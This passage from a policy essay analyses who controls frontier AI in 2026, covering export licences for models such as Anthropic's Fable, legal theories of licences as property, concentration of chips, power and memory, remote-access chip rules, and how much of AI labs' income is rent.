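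Officials also need a test for deciding which models to restrict, and *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) describes two. They could apply an incremental test, which is whether a model adds to what an adversary can already do, or a capability test, which is only whether it has a sensitive ability. Anthropic's defence of Fable depends on the incremental test, which the 2025 rule on weights also used when it exempted models weaker than the best open one. The capability test would cover nearly every frontier model. A serious argument for it is that officials who wait for proof that an ability is new may act too late. Hoefer also notes that it is easier to administer, because an agency can apply it without knowing what every other model can do.

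That ease is a reason to write the incremental test into law. Officials rarely get the blame for blocking a harmless model but may lose their careers for letting a dangerous one through, so they will tend to refuse when left to their own discretion. Honest users would then go without the model, while criminals could turn to an open-weight model with the same ability.

### Favouritism

The government and Anthropic were already in court when Lutnick wrote. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had refused to let the military use Claude for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. Trump and Pentagon head Pete Hegseth then designated the company a supply chain risk, told federal agencies to stop using its products, and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) called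 the evidence for these measures "slim". The judge ruled for Anthropic in August, finding the measures "illegal and baseless", according to WNYC's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*.

Hegseth also welcomed the June letter, and the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with similar abilities. This looks bad, but it does not prove that Lutnick was punishing Anthropic. He runs a different department from Hegseth, the complaint came from one of Anthropic's own investors, and OpenAI also limited the launch of GPT-5.6 that month at the government's request. With published criteria, outsiders could have checked whether Lutnick treated the two companies alike.

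Officials can favour a company by approving its model sooner. If rivals catch up with a model in four months, a 30-day review uses up a quarter of its lead. Fable was off for about 18 days, or 15 per cent of such a lead. An agency that approved one company's model in a week and another's in a month could change which of them led the market without refusing either a licence.

### Entrenched incumbents

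When Amodei's essay came out, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of proposing strict rules to lock in its own dominance. Compliance does burden small companies more. If tests, audits and extra security cost $50 million a year, they would take less than 0.1 per cent of revenue at a company earning $65 billion a year, as Anthropic was by August, and 10 per cent at one earning $500 million.

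The thresholds in the proposals partly address this complaint. The framework in Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would cover only models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, by companies that earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. A start-up could grow a long way before the rules applied to it. But a company trying to reach the frontier spends a billion dollars long before it earns that much, so it would face the full burden while still losing money.

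The FRONTIER Act is less likely to discourage entry because its strictest duty, continuous assessment by an independent body, starts only at $5 billion of revenue and $10 billion of development spending. Jayapal's framework is the most likely to discourage entry because it would require a charter even from small companies, although its ban on owning both AI systems and infrastructure would weaken the largest incumbents.

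### Picking the customers

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in June that extensive safety testing was not a bad idea, but "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers". The complaint has merit, because the organisations on Lutnick's list had the strongest tool for finding software flaws while their competitors did not, and none of them could know how long this arrangement would last.

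But Anthropic was already choosing who could use Mythos before the letter, and it continued to do so afterwards. Companies also make poor choices by a government's standards. The Atlantic Council cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI and Google had supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The sales were legal, although the Pentagon lists all three parent companies as likely to have ties to the Chinese military.

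A rejected customer has little recourse against either an official or a company, but has more against an official. Courts can make an official give reasons, as the supply chain case showed, whereas a company can usually turn a customer away without giving any. Altman's complaint is therefore a good argument for published criteria and a right of appeal, but a weaker one for leaving the choice to OpenAI.

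### Licensing speech

Some critics reject any licence for models, however fair, because American courts strongly distrust laws that require permission before publication. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged export licences for encryption code, and in 1999 an appeals panel held that the licensing unlawfully restrained speech. The court then withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules, so the court never gave a final answer.

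Weights are harder to defend as speech than Bernstein's code, which a person wrote to express an idea to others. Nobody chose the individual numbers in a model, which is also why they probably have no copyright. A developer can hardly argue both that the weights are too mechanical to have an author and that they are its own protected expression. Its users have a better claim, because they speak through the model and read its answers. Mowshowitz replies that governments already regulate many things that are about as speech-like. This describes current practice fairly, but a judge might still review a ban on publishing a file more strictly than a safety test for a commercial service.

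### When a licence belongs to its holder

*The New Property* (1964), by the legal scholar Charles Reich, is the classic account of what goes wrong when people depend on official permission. Reich observed that Americans' livelihoods increasingly came from things the government handed out, such as pensions, contracts, jobs and licences, and that officials treated these as privileges they could withdraw from people they disliked. One of his examples was Edward Barsky, a New York doctor jailed for refusing to give a congressional committee the records of an anti-fascist refugee organisation. The state then suspended his medical licence for six months, though nobody had complained about his medical work, and the Supreme Court upheld the suspension in 1954.

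Reich wanted such holdings to have protections like those of property. He thought officials should act only on reasons relevant to the licence, under known rules and after a fair hearing. If they withdrew a licence for policy reasons, through no fault of the holder, he thought compensation might be appropriate.

American courts accepted part of this. The Supreme Court cited Reich in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), when it required a hearing before officials could cut off welfare payments. In *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), it explained that people have property in a benefit only if existing rules entitle them to it, not merely because they hope to keep it. A holder's property claim is therefore weaker when officials have more discretion over the benefit.

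By this test, the organisations on Lutnick's list had no property right, because he could remove them at will. If a statute required officials to license any model that passed certain tests, a company that passed would have a right that nobody could take away without a fair process. Sales abroad would have less protection, since American courts have long held that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign countries. Legion claimed a "contractual right and license" to use Fable, as quoted in MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). But Anthropic granted that licence under its terms of use, and a private company cannot promise that the government will not interfere.

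Owning a licence in Reich's sense protects the holder against the state but not against competitors. Chicago taxi owners had this kind of property, but it did not entitle them to a market without Uber. They had paid a great deal for their licences because the city had kept them scarce. A government does not need to limit the number of licences for AI models, since licensing one company does not prevent it from licensing others. Regulators might still prefer to supervise three developers rather than thirty. If they limited entry for that reason, the licensed companies' extra profit would come from the state's decision, not from anything the companies had made.

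### What the state may demand in return

*Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, a 1984 case about trade secrets in pesticide data, also bears on how much a government may demand in return for a licence. To sell a pesticide in the United States, a company must register it and give the Environmental Protection Agency its test data. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on such data and objected when the agency used it to assess competitors' products and planned to publish some of it.

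The Supreme Court held that the strength of Monsanto's property right depended on what the government had said when the company submitted its data. From 1972 to 1978 the statute guaranteed that trade secrets would stay confidential, so using or publishing data submitted in those years could be a taking that required payment. After 1978 the statute specified in advance how the agency would use applicants' data. The Court held that a company that knew this and applied anyway had made a voluntary exchange, as long as the conditions were rationally related to a legitimate government interest.

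A licensing law could therefore require AI companies to hand over safety tests, security plans and incident reports, even if these contained trade secrets, as long as it set out the terms first. Anthropic had built and released Fable under an executive order that disclaimed any licensing, and it learned the terms of the commitments that ended the June controls only after the government had shut the model down. It accepted the terms without suing, so no court will compare its position with that of a company that had relied on the 1972 promise.

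Later cases limit the reach of *Monsanto*. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the government argued that raisin growers had to surrender part of their crop in exchange for permission to sell the rest. The Supreme Court refused to treat selling raisins as a special benefit, contrasting raisins, a healthy snack, with pesticides. In 2002, a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that would have required tobacco companies to give the state their ingredient lists, which the state could then publish.

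A frontier model that can find and exploit software flaws is more like a pesticide than a raisin, so licence conditions addressing its dangers should be upheld. A law that made companies publish their weights to get a licence would be much harder to defend on that ground, because publication would increase the danger that justified the licence. Congress would have to rely on a different purpose, such as competition, and might have to compensate the companies. Conditions unrelated to the danger would bring back Reich's worry. If officials had offered to restore Fable on condition that Anthropic lift its limits on military use, they would have been treating the company much as New York treated Dr Barsky.

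The government also cannot easily collect money through an export licence. The Constitution forbids Congress to tax exports, and the export control statute forbids the Commerce Department to charge a fee for a licence application. Anthropic did promise the government a "significant compute allocation" for testing and research, which is expensive because its customers cannot use those chips while evaluators run their tests.

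## Exclusive control of chips, power and data centres

While government evaluators run tests on Anthropic's chips, its customers cannot use those chips. Because compute is scarce in this way, the ordinary case for private ownership applies to a data centre almost as well as to a workshop. Chips also wear out and electricity is used up, so somebody has to keep paying for more, and few companies would fill a building with chips if strangers could run their own work on them.

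Giving each chip an owner prevents conflict over who may use it, but this works equally well with five owners or five million, so it does not settle how many chips one company may have. Nozick argued that a distribution is fair, however unequal, if it came about through people making things and exchanging them freely. But he added that if Locke's proviso forbids someone to appropriate all the drinkable water in the world, it also forbids them to buy it all. A company could therefore have good title to each of its chips and still hold too many, depending on its share of the supply and what that leaves for everyone else.

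### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* reports that Google owned the most, around a quarter of all the AI compute sold since 2022. About three quarters of Google's compute comes from chips it designed itself. Meta, Microsoft and Oracle rely mainly on Nvidia, and Amazon relies partly on its own designs.

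There is no public register of chips, so these estimates start from sales. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* adds up the sales that chip makers report to investors and divides the total among buyers, using company statements, analysts' estimates and press reports. It repeats the calculation many times with different plausible inputs and gives the median result. To compare different chips, it divides each one's top speed at 8-bit arithmetic by that of Nvidia's H100, so Google's seventh-generation chip counts as about 2.3 H100s. This measure doesn't account for memory, which often limits how well a chip runs a large model.

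Shares by country are harder to estimate. All five companies are American, so American companies own at least 71 per cent. But Epoch AI classifies chips by their owner's home country, not by where the chips are, and American cloud companies often build data centres abroad. Its Chinese total covers chips sold to companies based in China, including Huawei chips, but leaves out smuggled ones, so it is too low by an unknown amount. Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* charts the compute used to train notable models rather than chip ownership. The United States and China account for nearly all of that compute, although other countries may own many chips without training a notable model.

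The companies that train the leading models often own few of the chips they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five developers were using in December 2025, mostly from the electrical capacity of their data centres and from financial filings.

| Developer | Compute used, in millions of H100 equivalents | 90 per cent range | Main source of the chips |
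|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25 to 2.19 | Rented from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01 to 2.55 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84 to 1.72 | Rented, mainly from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61 to 1.64 | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55 to 0.70 | Its own |

The ranges for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that either could have been ahead. OpenAI's figure is the most reliable of the large ones because only OpenAI has published its power capacity over time. That capacity reached 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, three times as much as a year earlier.

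Anthropic rents many of its chips from Google, whose Gemini models compete with Claude. Google divides its compute among its own AI laboratory, its search and advertising businesses, and paying customers such as Anthropic, so owning the chips also gives it some power over a rival's product. The argument that a company may keep others away from its chips, as an owner may lock a workshop, does not cover this power, because workshop owners do not usually rent space to most of their competitors.

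### Buying, reserving and renting

A company has the most control over chips it buys, but even that control may be incomplete. Outside investors own part of some data centres, and others serve as collateral for loans, so lenders may have a claim on the chips if the owner defaults. The seller may also set conditions. At the end of November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (smaller companies whose main business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States to install software that can show US government auditors where the chips are.

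A company can also reserve chips before they are made. Some large cloud providers have memory contracts running to 2030 and 2031, according to ChannelNews' *Smartphone Prices Could Jump 30% In 2027 As AI Fuels Memory Shortage* (2026). These contracts help manufacturers justify building new factories, which take years to pay off, but they put latecomers at a disadvantage, including companies that cannot commit to purchases four years ahead. An advance contract gives a much weaker claim than ownership. If the manufacturer delivers the memory to someone else, the original buyer can usually sue only the manufacturer, much as a developer can enforce its terms of use only against people who accepted them.

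Developers can also lease chips for a fixed period. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times what it spent in 2025, and rents most of what it uses. SpaceX, which owns its chips, has started renting some to Anthropic and Google. When a lease ends, others can bid for the same chips. But a developer that can commit tens of billions of dollars will usually outbid a university, and the cloud company has good reason to prefer one large, reliable tenant.

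### The queue for electricity

A data centre's grid connection can be harder to get than its chips. Before a large power station or data centre connects, engineers have to work out whether the nearby lines and transformers can carry the extra power and what upgrades they need. American grid operators traditionally studied applications one at a time, in the order they arrived.

This is first possession applied to a place in line, and it caused the kind of rush that Haddock described. Developers could reserve a place for a project they might never build. When a project dropped out, engineers might have to repeat the studies for the projects behind it. According to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), power developers had more than 10,000 active requests at the end of 2022, covering over 2,000 gigawatts of generation and storage. Grid operators finished 2,179 studies that year, 68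 per cent of them late.

In July 2023, FERC's Order 2023 replaced "first-come, first-served" with "first-ready, first-served" for generators applying to connect to the grid. Developers must now show that they control 90 per cent of the site when they apply and all of it before the detailed engineering study. They pay larger deposits, which increase as the project advances, and a penalty if their withdrawal delays other projects or raises their costs. Engineers study applications in groups within 150 days and divide the cost of upgrades according to how much each project contributes to the need for them. Grid operators pay penalties for late studies.

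Order 2023 covers power stations but not data centres. Texas, which runs its own grid, has applied much the same idea to large users of power. In June 2026 the state's grid operator, ERCOT, was tracking requests for more than 438 gigawatts, nearly 89 per cent of them from data centres, according to Texas Energy Report's *PUC Approves ERCOT's Batch Zero Process for Connecting Large Electricity Users* (2026). KEDT's *ERCOT votes to streamline process for data centers* (2026) compares this with the state's record demand, which is less than a fifth as large. The requests from data centres alone come to about 13 times the 29.6 gigawatts that Stanford HAI estimated for all the world's AI data centres, so developers evidently don't expect to build most of what they have requested power for.

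ERCOT is now studying a first group of projects of at least 75 megawatts together. Mondaq's *PUCT Approves “Batch Zero” Framework* (2026) explains that developers without existing commitments had until 24 July to prove control of their site, post financial security and sign a notarised statement. Those who did should learn in April 2027 how much power they can have, and the others have to wait for a later group. KSAT's *As data centers jostle to get on Texas’ grid* (2026) reports an ERCOT official's example of a 500-megawatt data centre planned for 2028. If the lines could carry only 100 megawatts until an upgrade in 2030, the developer would get 100 megawatts at first and the other 400 after the upgrade. Users who build their own generators, or let ERCOT cut their supply when lines are full, can draw more.

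Readiness is a better test than order of arrival because it favours people who will use the connection, which Locke would have approved of. But providing deposits and land deeds takes money as well as seriousness, so a large cloud company will nearly always be readier than a start-up or a university. Officials can add other tests. In August, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre in the Texas queue. Patel (2026) reports in *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* that projects could lose access to the grid if they failed to disclose their owners, finances, water use and effects on the community.

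Elsewhere, federal and state officials are still arguing over who sets the rules for large power users. In June, FERC ordered the regional grid operators it regulates to show that their rules could handle these users or to propose better ones (National Law Review, *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load*, 2026). PJM, which runs the grid in much of the eastern United States, had a plan for cutting power to large users that did not bring matching new generation. FERC rejected most of the plan in October, finding that it intruded on the states' powers and appeared discriminatory (Howland, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*, 2026).

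Households may pay for a data centre's place in the queue through their electricity bills. On 3 December, Trump signed a law under which federal regulators will require new data centres to have a plan to pay for the demand they add or to build their own power supply, according to AP's *Trump signs bill to speed up permitting for energy projects*. This protects neighbours from some of the cost, but it also gives a further advantage to companies that can afford a power station.

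### The proviso and the memory shortage

Exclusive control of weights easily meets Locke's proviso that "enough, and as good" be left for others. The proviso is much harder to meet for memory chips, because the same few manufacturers supply them for phones, laptops and data centres. *AI is gobbling up the world’s memory chips* (Yang and Chang, 2026) describes how the largest manufacturers turned to the AI industry, whose chips use more advanced and more profitable memory, and left little for consumer electronics.

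The market research firm IDC estimates that AI orders and multi-year contracts now take up about half of manufacturers' available memory capacity, as reported in Mediasat's *IDC* (2026). It expects the average phone price to rise 28.7 per cent to $586 in 2026 and another 16.5 per cent to $682 in 2027, about 50 per cent more than in 2025.

The loss falls almost entirely on people who buy cheap phones. IDC expects manufacturers to ship about 180 million phones under $200 in 2027, down from 533 million in 2025, while shipments of more expensive phones would rise from about 740 million to about 770 million. Some of the more expensive phones will be models that used to cost just under $200, but total shipments would still fall by more than 314 million. Shipments of the cheapest phones are falling fastest. Manufacturers shipped 173 million phones under $100 in 2025, and IDC (2026) found that shipments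 in this group fell by almost 60 per cent in the second quarter of 2026. IDC expects total phone shipments in 2027 to fall by 20.1 per cent in the Middle East and Africa, compared with 3 per cent in the United States, according to Bez Kabli's *IDC cuts 2027 forecast for sub-$200 phones by 105 million* (2026).

These are forecasts, and IDC has revised them a good deal. In February it expected phone prices to rise 14 per cent in 2026, half its current figure. IDC and another firm, Counterpoint, both expect phone shipments to fall in 2027, but Counterpoint predicts a drop of 6 per cent, about half of IDC's figure. The estimate of half of memory capacity combines AI orders with long-term contracts, so AI's own share may be smaller.

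On a literal reading of Locke, AI companies have breached the proviso, since the memory left for phone makers is neither enough nor as good. The companies can answer that memory chips were never part of a common stock, because Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make them and may sell them to whoever pays most. Nozick's remark about buying all the water weakens this answer, because it implies that the proviso also covers purchases. Nozick offers a better answer, that the right comparison is with a world without private property, which would have no memory factories and no $100 phones.

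Whether that comparison is fair depends on what people may reasonably rely on. Gordon's concern for people shut out of something they depend on seems to apply here too. Many people in poor countries can get online or make payments only by phone, so a higher price can shut them out even though it is not a ban. Someone who could afford a phone in 2025 and no longer can has lost something, and the companies whose orders raised the price have given them nothing in return.

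Economists would object that high prices are supposed to ration memory and pay for more of it. IDC expects manufacturers' revenue to grow four- to fivefold in 2026, which gives them a strong reason to build. But it expects no relief before the second half of 2028, and thinks new factories will serve AI customers first because the margins are higher. Prices also depend on what people can pay rather than what they need. A cloud company can outbid someone with $100 to spend on a phone, even if the phone would matter far more to that person than the extra memory would to the company.

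The proviso gives the losers a claim to some compensation, but it does not show that AI companies must hand back their chips. Under Locke's rule against spoilage, the losers have a stronger complaint against any company that reserves memory it does not use. A company that runs its chips day and night can reply that it wastes nothing, but that defence is not available to one that signs contracts to 2031 mainly to keep rivals short of memory.

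### A right to compute

Legislators in Montana worried more about government control of compute than about companies holding most of it. Montana passed the first state "right to compute" law in April 2025, according to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025). New Hampshire legislators proposed a similar amendment to their state's constitution that year. The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) requires any state or local government restriction on privately owning or using computational resources for lawful purposes to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". American courts apply a similar test to laws that limit free speech, and few such laws pass it.

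The act's definition of computational resources covers software and machine learning as well as hardware, so it would protect someone who runs an open-weight model at home from a state ban on such models. It would not help the student with a leaked copy, because it does not change trade secret or other intellectual property law. Governments may still act against fraud, harmful deepfakes, and nuisances from data centres, so a town could deal with noisy cooling fans.

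Montana's act gives owners of chips a strong defence against the state, but it gives nothing to people without chips, since it does not oblige anyone to sell or rent to them. It does not bind private companies either, so a cloud provider can still close an account for reasons that a state official could not use. It also does not override federal law, which now contains the most important restrictions on who may use advanced chips.

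### Licences for chips and remote access

Export controls are easier to enforce on chips than on weights, because customs officers can intercept physical shipments. But until recently, Chinese companies that could not import Nvidia's best chips could rent them in data centres abroad, because the Commerce Department did not treat renting out computing power as an export.

A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closes much of this gap. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if they know the centre will give companies from China or other listed countries more than a set amount of computing power. The requirement also applies to data centre operators who had no part in importing the chips. Those already above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.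 Officials decide applications case by case, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). Systems that only recommend products or content are exempt, but according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), the rule still applies when an operator uses the chips to train a model for a Chinese company.

The limit is equivalent to about 750 H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). With that many chips, the 246 million chip-hours that Epoch AI estimated for training Grok 4 would take 37 years. The rule therefore prevents frontier training without a licence but still allows a fair amount of work with finished models. It counts computing power at one data centre or several linked ones, so a Chinese company could perhaps rent a few hundred chips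 in each of many unconnected ones. That would be enough to serve customers but not to train a frontier model, which needs its chips to work closely together.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if their suppliers report each month, so a Malaysian start-up needs a licence but Microsoft's data centre in the same city does not. The rule will tend to strengthen companies that already own most of the world's AI compute, whatever its effect on security.

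The department may not have had the power to issue it. The department had asked Congress for the Remote Access Security Act, which is not yet law. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) reports that the bill would let officials require a licence for remote access to controlled equipment where it could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. WilmerHale doubts that the department can regulate the service of providing computing power without such a statute.

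Congress may settle part of this through the annual defence bill. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that leaders in both houses have agreed to add three measures to it. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of chips comparable to Nvidia's Blackwell and limit remote access to advanced chips abroad. Eastland says the sales ban would last at least 18 months, whereas Lau and colleagues call it permanent. The Chip Security Act would require a way of tracking exported chips, and the Match Act would tighten controls on chipmaking machines.

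These bills would take decisions away from officials who have been inconsistent. Lau and colleagues report that by 11 May the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted shipments of its H200 chips to China. Six months later, the same department decided that a Chinese company should need a licence to rent the equivalent of more than 750 H100s from one foreign data centre.

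Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an article by a former congressman, argues that export controls on chips help China's own chip makers. He voted for the 1998 restrictions on satellite exports, which led foreign manufacturers to advertise satellites without American parts. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. The warning is reasonable, but these figures do not show that the controls caused the growth, because demand for AI chips rose nearly everywhere. They also do not measure how powerful the chips are.

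An earlier bill, the Gain AI Act, would have given American companies first claim on advanced chips before manufacturers could sell them to China. Nvidia successfully lobbied against it in 2025. The bill was partly meant to decide who gets chips first in a shortage. A security licence can block a sale to a Chinese company, but it doesn't decide who gets the chip instead, so the chip goes to the next highest bidder.

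### Public allocation

A government can also buy or rent compute and decide who uses it. India does this through its IndiaAI Mission, which uses public money and access to compute to support domestic AI companies (Kalash, 2026, *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*). The European Union is building "AI factories", centres where start-ups and researchers can use publicly funded supercomputers, and plans larger "gigafactories". In the United States, the National Science Foundation started a pilot of the National AI Research Resource in 2024. The pilot gives researchers time on computers from federal agencies and private companies.

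These programmes can serve people the market leaves out. A linguist who works on a language with few paying customers may get chips because a committee likes her project. But the committee must also reject some applicants, and may prefer established universities or companies the government favours. Altman's complaint about the government picking the customers applies here too, although a rejected applicant can still go to a cloud company.

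Scale is a bigger problem. A public programme with 10,000 H100s could give 1,000 research groups ten chips each all year round, or use all of them for almost three years on a single training run the size of Grok 4's. It could support a good deal of science but could not give the public a frontier model of its own. Governments also buy from the same short supply as everyone else, so unless they pay for new factories, a public data centre only changes who gets chips and memory. A Brazilian public data centre would now also need an American licence.

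Kalash suggests that AI companies that benefit from public power infrastructure, chip access or research grants should provide something in return, such as cheap computing time for universities and start-ups. This would use chips that already exist. A state could make providing computing time a condition of connecting a data centre to the grid, much as spectrum regulators require licence holders to serve a certain share of the population. Companies might build in a state that asked for less. In Montana, the condition might have to pass the strict test in the Right to Compute Act.

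## Who gains and who loses from exclusive control

A state that asks AI companies for cheap computing time in return for public help assumes that they can afford it. Whether they can depends on how much of their income they need to build and run models, and how much of it they earn only because nobody else is allowed to offer the same thing.

### What a frontier lab's income consists of

After paying to run its models, a lab may have three kinds of income left. Return on investment covers the cost of training and compensates investors for risk. Payment for scarce chips arises because customers want more answers than the available chips can produce. Rent is any further income the lab earns by keeping others from copying the weights.

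If a government took the return on investment, labs would probably build fewer models. Making a lab publish its weights would not remove the payment for scarce chips, because hosts would compete for the same chips. Of the three, only the rent could go to someone else without discouraging anyone from building a model or a data centre.

Anthropic's listing documents are the best public evidence on how large each part is. In the first half of 2026, the company kept about $85 of every $100 in revenue after the cost of serving customers, according to Tom's Hardware. It then spent about $19 on partner fees and marketing, at least $36 on compute for training, research and its own use, and about $34 on everything else, including staff. These costs came to about $89, so it made an operating loss.

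The loss does not rule out rent, because a lab that raises its research budget as fast as its income can keep reporting losses however much rent it earns. After paying for serving, partner fees and marketing, Anthropic had nearly $10.8 billion left from the first half of 2026. That was more than its operating loss for all of 2025, which was a little over $8 billion according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $42 Billion Loss & $518 Billion Spending Plan*. The company spent the money on new models.

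Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, which it attributed mainly to $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). It said that short-term compute costs "significantly more" than compute under its multi-year contracts, but did not say how much more. If the difference were 50 per cent, about $1.7 billion of the $5.0 billion would be a premium paid to chip owners because chips are scarce, about three times the operating loss.

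Scarcity also helps Anthropic, which ordered much of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, before demand surged. Its revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, then fell to $1.72 in the third, according to Sacra, an investment research firm. Some of the rise came from signing chip contracts before the shortage got worse, and Anthropic would have had that gain even if rivals had its weights.

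The 85 cents therefore includes all three kinds of income, and the accounts do not separate them. Separating them would require the cost and revenue of each model and the current market price of the chips Anthropic has already reserved. Prices for similar models with public weights offer another way to estimate the split.

### Closed and open-weight prices

Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, compared the prices of 152 models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can buy answers from hundreds of models. Open-weight models cost 87 per cent less per input token than closed models with the same score on a combined benchmark. The number of companies hosting models on OpenRouter grew from 27 in November 2024 to 90 in December 2025, and 14 open-weight models each had at least ten hosts. Hosts of open-weight models changed their prices about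 three times as often as sellers of closed models.

The 87 per cent discount is close to the 85 per cent of revenue that Anthropic keeps after serving costs. This is what we would expect if competition between hosts pushes prices down towards serving costs. But the figures cover different models and periods, and benchmarks leave out much of what customers want.

In *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, Nagle and Yue (2025) found that closed models on the same marketplace cost six times as much as open-weight ones, yet accounted for about 80 per cent of tokens and over 95 per cent of revenue. In many cases customers could have switched to an open-weight model that was cheaper and scored higher. Nagle and Yue estimated that switching would have saved users $24.8 billion across the whole market in 2025, about 70 per cent of what they spent.

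That estimate of the rent is generous, because OpenRouter handles under 1 per cent of the market and the calculation gives no value to reliability, privacy or trust in the supplier. Any extra that customers pay for those things buys them a better service. If they stay because switching is a nuisance, the lab profits from their inertia, and might still do so after publishing its weights.

Customers on OpenRouter have since become more willing to switch. Tunguz reports in *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* that open-weight models produced 69.1 per cent of the tokens in a recent snapshot. In *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), a July test of long chains of software tasks, a cheap DeepSeek model tied with Claude Opus 4.8 for second place. GPT-5.5 came first by 3.6 points, with overlapping margins of error, at about 22 times the cost.

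Near the frontier, the price difference can be much smaller. Moonshot AI launched K3 at $15 per million output tokens. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) lists OpenAI's closed GPT-5.6 Sol at $20 and GPT-5.6 Terra at $12 in late September. Models use different numbers of tokens for the same task, so the comparison is rough, but K3's price per token is not 87 per cent lower than either.

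Competition between hosts of open-weight models has not produced a single price. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on three kinds of task and found that some hosts charged up to 8.8 times as much as others for the same weights. The expensive hosts were faster but no more accurate. In five of the 18 combinations of model and task, the cheapest host was not acceptably accurate. A buyer who found the cheapest adequate host typically paid half as much as one who chose the most expensive, but finding that host required testing, which is easier for a company than for an individual.

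### Shareholders and suppliers

Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic plans to pay no dividends, so its shareholders gain mostly through the value of their shares, and that its founders keep lasting control through a special class of share. According to Sacra, the company recorded $94.3 billion of non-cash charges in the first nine months of 2026, mainly because notes that investors could convert into shares had become more valuable. That increase counts as a loss in the company's accounts, but the investors who held the notes gained.

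The market valued Anthropic at roughly $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading in November, according to the Associated Press. By Mowshowitz's account, it had raised $141 billion before the listing and still held $131 billion, so it had used up only about $10 billion of investors' money. Investors evidently expect profits far above what the company has cost them so far. Part of the valuation reflects expected rent, and part is a bet that Anthropic will keep building better models. Early investors also took the risk that the lab would fail.

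Suppliers are in a safer position. Rijo puts Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases at about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, found that seven of Anthropic's contracts total $630 billion, and that it cannot cancel 70 per cent of that amount even if it does not use the capacity. Amazon and Google gain in several ways because they invest in Anthropic, sell it computing power, resell Claude and compete with it, as the Hindustan Times points out.

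OpenAI's 2025 accounts, made public through the press, show a similar pattern. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* reports that OpenAI had costs of $34 billion and paid close to half of that to Microsoft. These payments exceeded OpenAI's revenue of $13.07 billion.

### Paying users and people priced out

A small number of large customers provide most of Anthropic's income. According to Sacra, about 11,900 of them paid $26.1 billion in the year to September 2026, or 74 per cent of revenue. That is about $2.2 million each, compared with about $230 each for the roughly 40 million other customers. American firms expected to spend an average of $2,068 per employee on AI in 2026, up from $1,358 in 2025, according to an Atlanta Fed survey (2026).

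Exclusive control makes customers pay more, and it shuts out people who would pay the cost of running the model but not the full price. How many people it shuts out depends on how strongly demand responds to price. In *State of AI* (2026), a study of OpenRouter data, models that were 10 per cent cheaper had only about 0.5 to 0.7 per cent more use. If customers respond that weakly, exclusive control mostly moves money from buyers to sellers and shuts few people out. But the study compares different models, and it provides little evidence about people who never opened an account because of the price.

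Many people priced out of the best model can still use a weaker one. Anthropic spent at most $640 million on free access in the first half of 2026, by Tom's Hardware's estimate. *Vibe Coding* (2026) divides the market into a premium tier for models like Mythos, a middle tier of generally available frontier models, and a bottom tier of open-weight models that people run themselves at almost no extra cost per use. A student writing essays loses little by waiting some months for an open-weight model to catch up, but the delay may seriously harm a hospital whose attackers already have a newer model.

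### Rival developers

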